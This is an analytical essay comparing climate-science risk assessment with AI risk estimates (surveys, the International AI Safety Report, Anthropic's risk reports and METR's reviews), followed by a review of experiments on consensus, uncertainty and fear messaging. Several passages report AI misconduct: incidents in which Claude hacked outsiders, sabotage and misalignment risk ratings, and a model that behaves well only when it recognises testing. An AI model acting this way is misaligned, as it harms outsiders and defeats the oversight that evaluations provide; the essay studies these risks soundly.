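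A group that must agree on every sentence can still report an extreme outcome. The authors only had to agree that the evidence for a 1.6-metre rise in sea level was weak and that readers should know about it, not that the sea might well rise that far. This is the clearest evidence that the 2007 assessment left out the tail unnecessarily, although its authors had less research to work with.

Some scientists still think the main projections are too low. ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026), a campaign group's summary of recent research, describes an April 2026 paper which warns that ice-sheet models still can't capture some processes. The paper says governments may need to plan for at least a metre of sea-level rise this century unless they adopt policies to achieve the lowest emissions. It also says the IPCC should keep reporting extreme risks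 in its next assessment.

### Business as usual and the hot models

Climate researchers have also erred by being too dramatic. Many of their most alarming numbers assume the RCP8.5 pathway, in which greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre by 2100. Researchers and journalists often called this "business as usual", which suggests the world is heading there unless governments act. Bamber and colleagues described their 5°C world, which is roughly as warm as RCP8.5, as "closer to business as usual". But even *Climate Endgame* acknowledges that such high emissions look unlikely.

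The label matters because a tail estimate may depend on the pathway. The experts gave about a 5% chance of more than two metres if the world warms by 5°C. Suppose there is a 10% chance of that much warming, and leave aside the small chance of such a rise in cooler worlds. Then

$$P(\text{more than 2 m}) = 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.5\%.$$

A reader who assumes 5°C of warming is the default will think the danger is ten times as great. Bamber's experts were asked only what would happen at a given temperature, so their answers could be entirely right about ice and still mislead this reader.

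The least-drama paper contains a related mistake. Brysse and colleagues wrote that emissions before the 2008 financial crisis had followed the IPCC's high-end scenarios, so the "worst-case scenario" had come true. They counted this as another sign of underestimation, while noting an objection that such scenarios weren't meant to be reliable over short periods. The objection was sound, because a decade of fast growth in emissions was weak evidence of what would happen over the rest of the century. The case should no longer count as a sign of underestimation.

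Climate models can also overestimate warming. Many of those built for the IPCC's 2021 assessment showed more warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide than the previous generation had, and more than the IPCC's own review of the evidence supported. Slangen and colleagues report that using the new models with the methods of the 2013 assessment raises the median warming this century from 1.9°C to 2.5°C on a middle pathway. Because the ocean responds slowly, the top of the likely range for sea level in 2100 rises by only 3 to 7 centimetres.

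The IPCC checked simpler models against records such as past warming and the heat the ocean had absorbed. It then used them to keep its projections in line with the rest of the evidence, instead of accepting the hotter results as they were. Slangen and colleagues call this a marked change from earlier assessments. Separate measurements of ocean temperature from 2005 to 2019 also gave reason for caution about the new models' faster warming.

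Brysse and colleagues criticized the IPCC's 2007 assessment for doing little to explore the implications of a large computing experiment, which had found a nearly 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by more than 8°C. In 2021, the IPCC again set alarming model results aside, but it used a test that would also have counted against a model that warmed too slowly. That makes the 2021 decision hard to call a bias, even though looking only at which results were discounted would suggest the same preference for less drama both times.

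## Whether AI risk assessments lean towards caution or alarm

Brysse and colleagues traced the IPCC's caution to scientists' preference for restraint, their fear of attack and their need to agree on a text. If the same pressures act on AI researchers, the risk estimates that reach ministers will tend to be too low. But AI researchers also have reasons to sound alarmed, and some work for companies with a financial interest in what the estimates show. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction against outcomes, so evidence of bias in either direction has to come from interviews, survey design and outside reviews of companies' claims.

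### Restraint in universities, candour in companies

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked about AI systems that do AI research, and about an intelligence explosion, in which such systems build ever better successors until they no longer need people. A doctoral student said that academics who raise the idea risk a reputation as "a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at an AI company thought academics avoided it for fear of losing funding. A professor described scepticism as part of university culture, where people assume that anyone who doesn't criticise an idea doesn't know enough. These accounts resemble what ozone and ice-sheet scientists told Brysse and O'Reilly.

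The interviewees described nearly the opposite at the leading AI companies. All of those who worked there said they regularly discussed AI improving itself, and one said the company's leaders raised the dangers themselves. The climate pattern may therefore hold for university researchers but not for company staff such as Hubinger, whose estimates get much of the attention.

These accounts come from a small and unusual group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion". They recruited ten of the final 25 participants through contacts and recommendations. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. A sample chosen this way can't show how common that opinion is, but the participants' accounts of their own workplaces are better evidence.

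The need to agree on a text matters less for AI than it did for climate, because most published estimates come from individuals. Irving could give his 50% estimate without anyone's approval, and survey respondents answer alone. Only official assessments require agreement on a text, as IPCC reports do.

### Who joins, who profits and who gets quoted

People who worry about AI are more likely to work on making it safe, and this can raise the average estimate in the field even if everyone is honest. Suppose half of all AI researchers put the risk at 2% and half at 20%, for a mean of 11%. If the worried half are four times as likely to go into AI safety, the mean among safety researchers is

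$$\frac{1 \times 2\% + 4 \times 20\%}{5} = 16.4\%.$$

Company staff told Field and colleagues about a similar effect, in which "deep believers" leave universities for the leading labs. We can't tell from this effect which half is right. Some people are worried because they have studied the subject closely, so a minister who ignored everyone in AI safety to avoid bias would also lose their knowledge.

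The more sceptical interviewees pointed out that AI companies answer to investors instead of peer reviewers, so they gain by exaggerating what their systems can do. That is a good reason to distrust their claims about capabilities, but a weaker reason to distrust their warnings of extinction, since a company that says its product might kill everyone invites regulation. However, such a warning also advertises how powerful the product is.

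Companies can also gain by playing risks down. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. He replied to critics with a list of safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for state AI laws when regulation was unpopular. Amodei accepted that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each measure, so a company's conduct is hard to use as evidence of what its leaders believe.

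*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 4,260 AI researchers, offers broader evidence of commercial pressure. It found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI. The sample included all kinds of firms, whereas Field and colleagues' company interviewees came from a handful of leading labs, so both findings could be right. The survey can't separate the effect of working for a firm from the views people held when they joined.

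Journalists and broadcasters also influence which expert views reach the public. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and only 16 neutral, whereas a third of conclusions about AI's effect on human relationships were neutral. The data come from one podcast whose host chooses the guests, but they suggest a bias towards strong opinions on both sides, which would make experts seem more divided without making them seem more worried on average.

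These pressures act on different people, and nobody has measured their strength, so counting the pressures in each direction won't tell us whether the estimates are too high or too low.

### Whether the AI Impacts question suggests its answer

Critics think the best-known survey has an alarmist slant, even though a large survey should depend less on who seeks attention. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects their objections to the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said that many of them reflected the perspective of people who already feared extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that someone will build a machine able to outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University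 of Amsterdam answered the survey and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Other critics noted that AI Impacts got some of its money from funders in effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to the dangers of AI.

Dietterich's point about assumptions doesn't apply to the question behind the 5% median, which covered only "future AI advances". Respondents who thought such advances would never come could answer 0%. Van Erven's objection is more serious. A researcher who has to imagine the mechanism herself may be guessing at something she has never thought through.

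Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to criticism of its methods in the AI Impacts FAQ. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page, so few can have quit over the word "extinction". Only about one in ten said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median estimate was also 5%.

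That last result is good evidence that the 5% median did not come from AI safety enthusiasts. It also makes the 5% less credible as expert judgment, because people who could barely remember thinking about the question gave the same median as everyone else. Dietterich doubts that most respondents did a careful risk analysis. Grace largely accepts this. She calls the answers rough estimates and thinks they are mainly useful for disproving the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried.

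Dietterich's refusal shows how the survey could still have lost sceptics. A tiny poll of people who turned down the 2024 round suggested to Grace that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though she thinks the real share is lower. We can estimate how much this would matter. About 17,000 of the 20,000 researchers contacted in 2023 did not take part. Suppose 1,700 of them stayed away out of scepticism and would all have answered below 5%, and the rest resembled the people who replied. The median for all 20,000 would then be the answer at the following point in the actual responses, counting from the lowest:

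$$\frac{10{,}000 - 1{,}700}{20{,}000 - 1{,}700} \approx 45\%.$$

According to Grace, the answer at the 45th percentile was still 5%. The median would fall only if many more sceptics had not replied, or if the other non-respondents also differed from the people who did. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspects that the two groups differ. She ignored her invitation because she rarely does extra work for strangers, and she guesses that the people who reply are more junior or keener to be heard.

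AI Impacts found that some groups were less likely to reply to its survey and also answered differently, though not all in the same direction. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average researcher, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, and their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher.

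People may also type 5% when they mean something far smaller, as the college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment may have done. Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. She adds that it would be strange to read answers of 10% or 50% as confused versions of tiny numbers. Her argument works for people who had a tiny number in mind, but less well for those who had no number in mind before taking the survey.

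Grace says that answers to the survey change with the wording, and that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction itself. Some respondents wrote about other disasters, and she thinks the share for extinction may be low. According to Scientific American, the headlines of January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Journalists who left out "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" made the result sound more alarming than the answers respondents gave.

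### What researchers name as their biggest worry

O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking AI researchers for the probability of a catastrophe hides the variety of their opinions. Their survey instead asked an open question, so that researchers could raise dangers in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 replies by subject.

| | AI Impacts | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When researchers answered | Autumn 2023 | June and July 2024 |
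| People contacted | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Question | Probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Result | Median of 5% | 3.4% named existential risk |

The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and that policymakers should deal with harms the public already cares about instead of speculating about future ones.

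The 3.4% figure doesn't show that the other researchers are unconcerned about extinction. The question asked only for each person's greatest worry, so a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and thinks a flood of misinformation is almost certain could name misinformation. No worry came close to a majority. Nearly nine in ten researchers didn't name malicious use, but that doesn't mean they are unconcerned about it.

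The figure also depends on how the team sorted the replies. The team counted worries about "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. The AI Impacts question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so a fairer comparison would include at least some of these replies. The three categories add up to 8.4% of replies, about the same as misinformation, but their combined share is lower if some replies fell into more than one category. Many worries about control also have nothing to do with extinction.

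So a median of 5% and a share of 3.4% can both be right. The London survey shows that most AI researchers don't think about extinction more than anything else, which a minister who has read only about p(doom) might not realise. It doesn't show that they consider extinction very unlikely. It also found that 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% could agree.

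The London survey is more exposed than the AI Impacts survey to bias from who replied. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The answers they analysed came from about 4.3% of the people contacted, less than a third of the AI Impacts rate. They acknowledge that people who reply to such surveys are unlikely to be typical. They also found that answers varied with whether researchers thought human-level general AI was inevitable. About 5% of those who did named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. For hype, the figures were 2% and 10%.

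### How official assessments word the disagreement

The International AI Safety Report is the closest AI has to an IPCC assessment, because it needs wording that experts with opposing views can accept. The January 2025 edition reported that experts disagreed greatly about whether people would lose control of AI within several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest probability but would be severe enough to deserve attention. The report didn't endorse any of these views, but it described broad agreement that the systems of the time were not capable of causing such a loss of control. The 2026 edition repeated this judgment about current systems, but added that they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously.

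Readers can see that the authors disagree and what each side thinks, which is roughly what Socolow asked of the IPCC. But "some" could mean two experts or forty. Bengio, who leads the report, has signed public statements that treat extinction as a serious danger, but the report doesn't present his view as everyone's. The need to agree may have moderated the text, as Brysse and colleagues suspected happened in climate science, or the text may accurately describe a divided field.

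The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early on weak evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm. The report describes both mistakes as real without saying which is worse, so this passage leans towards neither caution nor alarm and leaves governments to decide how much evidence is enough.

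The United Nations General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members and a mandate to summarise research without prescribing policy. When its members disagree about loss of control, they can report the disagreement or include only the findings they all accept. If they leave the disagreement out, readers will learn mostly about present systems, because those are what experts agree about.

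### Anthropic's ratings and METR's reviews

AI companies now publish risk assessments of their own models, and outsiders have begun to check them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) rated the risk that the company's summer 2025 models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Evan Hubinger, one of the report's two internal reviewers, later gave an estimate of more than 10%, but for future systems. People at Anthropic would seem much less worried to a reader who saw only the rating than to one who saw only Hubinger's estimate.

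By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, after finding a gap in its automated safeguards that it had overlooked for eleven months. The earlier weapons rating was therefore too reassuring because Anthropic didn't know about the gap, an error that can occur without any reluctance to sound alarming.

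The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) show how the company builds its case. One claim is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, two of which call such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. In an invented example, we start from even odds, and each of four arguments would on its own lower the probability to 30%. If the arguments use separate evidence, the combined odds are

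$$\left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^4 \approx 0.034,$$

or a probability of about 3.3%. If all four rest on the same evidence, the probability stays at 30%. A model that recognises when people are testing it, and behaves well only then, could undermine several of the arguments at once. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they described its case as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't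 confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. That reason would weaken as models became more capable.

Two further reviews, both from 5 November, examine the speed of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but concludes that the August report understated the acceleration and that the models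 had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

In these cases the outside reviewers were less reassured by the evidence than Anthropic was, though they accepted the August report's overall ratings. Commercial pressure to play down risk could explain the difference, but so could ordinary overconfidence, and METR's detailed reviews cover only a few reports from one company. Anthropic also invited the criticism, which a company determined to hide its risks would be unlikely to do.

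Anthropic also had some control over what the reviewers could publish. It could have vetoed the October review, although Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they kept all their conclusions. For the assessment of acceleration, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check them as they could check the IPCC's sources. Even researchers who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it.

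### A short record and a fast-moving subject

Climate scientists could compare the IPCC's projections with thirty years of satellite measurements. So far, people have only been able to check claims about AI capabilities over a few months or years, and several prominent ones were too low. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's test scores, and Anthropic understated how fast its research was accelerating. These errors are a reason to suspect that assessments underestimate how fast AI is progressing, but not necessarily how dangerous it is.

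More measurements of present systems may not settle how great the danger is. In the podcast interviews, Koçak and colleagues found that opponents on existential risk disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy answers that an existential disaster leaves no second chance. A glaciologist can watch the ice for early signs of collapse, but LeCun and Yampolskiy could see the same AI incident and disagree about what it implies for a far more capable system.

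AI also changes so quickly that an honest assessment can be too low by the time anyone reads it. O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers by July 2024 and published their paper in March 2026, about 20 months later. At the recent rate of sea-level rise, the sea gains about 6 millimetres in that time, which hardly affects a coastal planner. If some AI capability doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of

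$$2^{20/6} \approx 10.$$

This delay makes an assessment too reassuring only if the danger grows along with the capability and safeguards don't keep up. Evaluators have the same difficulty with tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks, but it relied partly on information from Anthropic.

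## How audiences respond to consensus, uncertainty and fear

An accurate estimate of AI risk can still mislead a minister if she misreads it or distrusts whoever gives it to her. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people respond to scientific messages, but most concern climate change or health and only a few concern AI. In the better experiments, researchers choose at random who sees the message and compare those people with a control group that doesn't.

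Many of these studies report the result as Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If $d = 0.5$ and we pick one person from each group at random, the person who saw the message gives the higher answer about 64% of the time. If $d = 0.1$, it is about 53%, barely above the 50% we would expect by chance.

### The 97% figure and the gateway belief model

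The most heavily tested message is that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. The figure is best known from a 2013 study in which John Cook and colleagues read the abstracts of 11,944 papers on climate change. About two-thirds of the abstracts took no position on the cause, and 97% of the rest said or implied that people were responsible. Cook's study counted papers, but surveys of climate scientists have produced similar figures. Much of the public greatly underestimates the agreement. In a 2014 survey, only 12% of Americans put it at 90% or more.

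Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, proposed that learning that scientists agree changes people's other opinions in two steps. In their model, people first become more likely to believe that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and they worry about it more. These changes then make them more willing to support action.

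They tested the model on 1,104 Americans, who answered questions on scales from 0 to 100, read either a version of the 97% message or unrelated news, and then answered again. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points compared with the control group. Each further point of perceived agreement went with a rise of 0.12 points in belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 in belief that people cause it and 0.07 in worry. Each of these in turn went with a small rise in support for action, and the two beliefs also added to worry. Multiplying along each route and adding the routes together gives the total effect on support:

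$$12.8 \times (0.12 \times 0.08 + 0.15 \times 0.08 + 0.07 \times 0.19 + 0.12 \times 0.07 \times 0.19 + 0.15 \times 0.13 \times 0.19) \approx 0.5.$$

Even if the model is entirely right, then, reading the message once raises support for action by about half a point out of 100.

### Kahan's criticism

The published averages for belief, worry and support combined the people who had read the message with the control group. Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, separated the two groups and found that the control group had changed too. Median belief in climate change was 81 across the whole sample beforehand and 86 in both groups afterwards, although the control group had read about topics such as a *Star Wars* cartoon series. The two groups' final averages for support for action differed by 2.5 points, which could easily be chance.

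He also objected that the experiment randomised only the message. People whose worry increased also tended to become more supportive of action, but something else could have caused both changes. Even the large effect on perceived agreement may partly reflect memory of the message, since nearly a third of the people who had just read "97%" gave that figure when asked how many scientists agree.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, replied that Kahan should have compared how much each person changed instead of only their final answers. On that measure, the message had a significant effect on worry and on belief that people cause climate change. The effect on support was still not significant by the usual two-sided test, and they attributed this to the control group having only 115 people. Their objection about sample size is reasonable,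 because Kahan's comparison of final answers could reliably detect only differences of about 4.5 points or more, nine times what the model predicts.

They had already repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans before Kahan's criticism appeared. *The Gateway Belief Model*, which reports that study in full, found that the message had a significant effect on every outcome, including support for action. But on a scale from 1 to 7, support rose by 0.11 among people who saw the message and by 0.03 in the control group. Kahan was right that the 2015 data did not show a direct effect on support. The repeat experiment did show one, at least in the United States, but it is too small to matter much in a single conversation.

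### The test in 27 countries

Nearly all the earlier experiments took place in rich, English-speaking countries. For *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) recruited 10,527 people on six continents, more than two-thirds of them with university degrees. The table compares their results for the 97% message with those of the large American experiment.

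| Outcome | 6,301 Americans ($d$) | 27 countries ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that people cause it | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

In both columns, the effect is smaller for outcomes further from the message's content. The 27-country effect on support has a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.08, so it could be zero.

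Većkalov and colleagues also tested a more alarming message, which added that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. People who read it gave higher estimates of how many scientists see a crisis ($d = 0.23$ compared with the control group). But they were no more likely than readers of the plain 97% message to call it a crisis themselves, to worry or to support action. One reason may be that the 88% figure was less surprising. Before reading anything, participants had underestimated the 97% by an average of 12 percentage points and the 88% by only 4.

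Kahan worried that such messages would make some conservatives more hostile to climate science. A 2016 experiment found this effect among American supporters of free markets, but the same researchers did not replicate it in a larger sample. In the 27 countries, people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists changed their estimates of scientific agreement slightly more than others did, probably because their initial estimates were further from 97%.

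Researchers still disagree about whether consensus messages affect policy support. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pools nine studies with 12,975 participants and finds that the messages raise support indirectly, by changing other beliefs first. Većkalov and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis, which also covered other kinds of climate message and found no effect on support. When Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) placed a consensus statement inside a news article, where most people would encounter it, their 1,048 participants raised their estimates of scientific agreement but changed no other attitude. The effects may also fade. Kahan describes an experiment by Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov in which a consensus message made people more confident that human activity causes climate change, but six months later their answers no longer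 differed significantly from those they gave before reading it.

An adviser who wants the minister to know what scientists think should therefore tell her, preferably with a number. In an experiment with a national sample of Americans, *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) found that people gave higher estimates of agreement after reading a number than after reading words alone. The adviser should expect the number to have very little effect on the minister's policy.

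AI researchers are not nearly unanimous about extinction, though they agree on more modest claims about present systems. The closest climate parallel may be *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, whose participants read that either 97% or 63% of climate scientists agreed, or read no message. Their beliefs moved with perceived agreement. Announcing a bare majority may therefore make readers who had assumed near-unanimity less convinced.

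### Ranges and trust

Scientists often fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments that tested this on a total of 5,780 people. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment, migration or global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others were told in words that the true figure might be higher or lower.

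People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. "Between 5% and 10%" should therefore reduce trust less than "about 7%, though this is uncertain".

The ranges in van der Bles's experiments were for facts that statisticians had measured, and they were usually narrow. The middle 90% of AI researchers' answers about extinction or disempowerment ran from 0% to 70%, a far wider range that reflects disagreement among people rather than measurement error. In 2020, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on both kinds of uncertainty and found that error ranges and probabilities usually had a positive effect or none on readers' responses, while news that experts disagree tended to have a negative effect. Reporting the whole spread of opinion about AI may therefore reduce trust more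 than van der Bles's experiments suggest.

Robert Socolow, who had asked the IPCC to describe its authors' disagreements, later helped test how people respond when scientists give best and worst cases. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Lauren Howe, Socolow and their colleagues showed a national sample of 1,174 Americans a prediction of sea-level rise. Some saw only the most likely rise, while others also saw the worst case or both the best and worst cases.

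Giving both the best and worst cases raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by about eight percentage points. Adding only the worst case did not increase trust. The researchers call the full range "bounded uncertainty" because it shows readers how far off the prediction might be in either direction. Some participants also read that nobody could calculate the full damage because storm surges are unpredictable. Mentioning this "unbounded uncertainty" eliminated the gain in trust from giving the range.

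At least if the aim is trust, the result supports showing the minister a range rather than only the worst case. It also suggests a difficulty for AI, because a range of expert answers doesn't limit what AI might do in the way that a best and worst case limit how far the sea might rise. A researcher can truthfully say that her colleagues' answers ran from 0% to 100%, but if she adds that none of them rests on a good model, she is admitting unbounded uncertainty. Presenting a polished range without that admission might earn her more trust than she deserves.

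### How readers hear "very unlikely"

Readers can also misunderstand the IPCC's calibrated language. In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked Americans what probabilities they thought sentences from an IPCC report were meant to convey. Budescu and his colleagues extended this work to more than 10,000 participants in 24 countries in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). In both studies, people interpreted the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely" (at least 90%) to mean something lower and "very unlikely" (at most 10%) to mean something higher.

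For climate change, this mistake mostly makes the science sound less certain than it is, because the IPCC's main findings are at the "likely" end of the scale. For extinction by AI, it would usually make the risk sound higher than researchers think it is. If an adviser turned the researchers' median of 5% into "very unlikely" and a minister took this to mean 25%, her estimate would be five times theirs.

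Printing the range next to the word, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", brought people's interpretations closer to the IPCC's definitions. Giving the IPCC's table of definitions separately helped less in the 2009 experiment, so the number should be in the sentence. Numbers don't completely solve the problem, since some people who answer in percentages seem unable to express very small risks. But if an adviser uses only words, the minister chooses her own number and no one else knows what it is.

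### When frightening messages work

The research on fear is older and mostly about health. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 127 articles, covering 27,372 participants. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of $d = 0.29$ compared with milder messages or none. That is several times the effect of consensus messages on support for climate policy. They found no conditions in which fear reliably made people do the opposite of what the message recommended.

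The effect was larger when the message also told people that they could do something about the danger, and when it asked for a single action, such as getting vaccinated, instead of a lasting change of habits. An earlier meta-analysis, by Kim Witte and Mike Allen in 2000, found that people responded most defensively, for instance by dismissing the message or avoiding thinking about it, when it aroused strong fear without offering an effective remedy. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues included only experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and measured what people did. They found that the threat affected behaviour only when people believed they could act, but few experiments met their criteria, so this conclusion rests on little data.

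The main difficulty in applying the health research to AI is that a smoker who fears cancer can stop smoking, while a citizen who fears superintelligence can do little more than vote, protest or write to a politician. A minister can change the law. If the health research applies at all, a frightening briefing is more likely to move her than to move the public, provided it includes a policy she could adopt.

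Fear has also had mixed results in climate communication. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and a large international team tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One set out to provoke negative emotions with alarming facts about climate change. No single approach was best at everything:

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Increase |
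|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel close to the reader's own life | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share climate information | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Effort on a task that paid for tree planting | None | – |

Several interventions reduced the effort people put into the tree-planting task, and most effects were limited to people who weren't already sceptical of climate change.

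The frightening intervention therefore increased information sharing far more than any intervention increased support for a policy. If people respond similarly to messages about AI, a post with millions of views may have persuaded few of the people who saw it. But sharing can matter politically, because ministers notice what people are discussing.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

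Critics often say that existential warnings about AI draw attention away from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic dangers, its present harms or its benefits.

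Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, they worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern, so that worrying about a new danger makes them worry less about old ones. It is weaker evidence about parliaments and newspapers, which do have fixed time and space, so a hearing on superintelligence can take time from one on automated hiring.

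Headlines about catastrophe are one way to lead with the worst case, so the experiment also shows that leading with it can raise concern. It didn't compare those headlines with a median, a range or a consensus statement.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments with messages that scientists agree about AI's benefits. The messages increased support for AI research indirectly. They raised perceived agreement, which was linked to more favourable beliefs and more hope. Kahan's objection applies again, because this kind of indirect effect partly depends on correlations between opinions. Still, perceived consensus may be a gateway to support for AI as well as to concern about it, and companies could use it as easily as campaigners.

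Agreement among AI researchers may also persuade people less than agreement among climate scientists. According to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), Americans view AI scientists more negatively than they view climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI research is causing unintended consequences. Someone who thinks AI researchers are reckless may distrust their warnings, or may find the warnings more believable because they confirm her suspicions.

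### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed his argument for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what people said at the start and end of the event.

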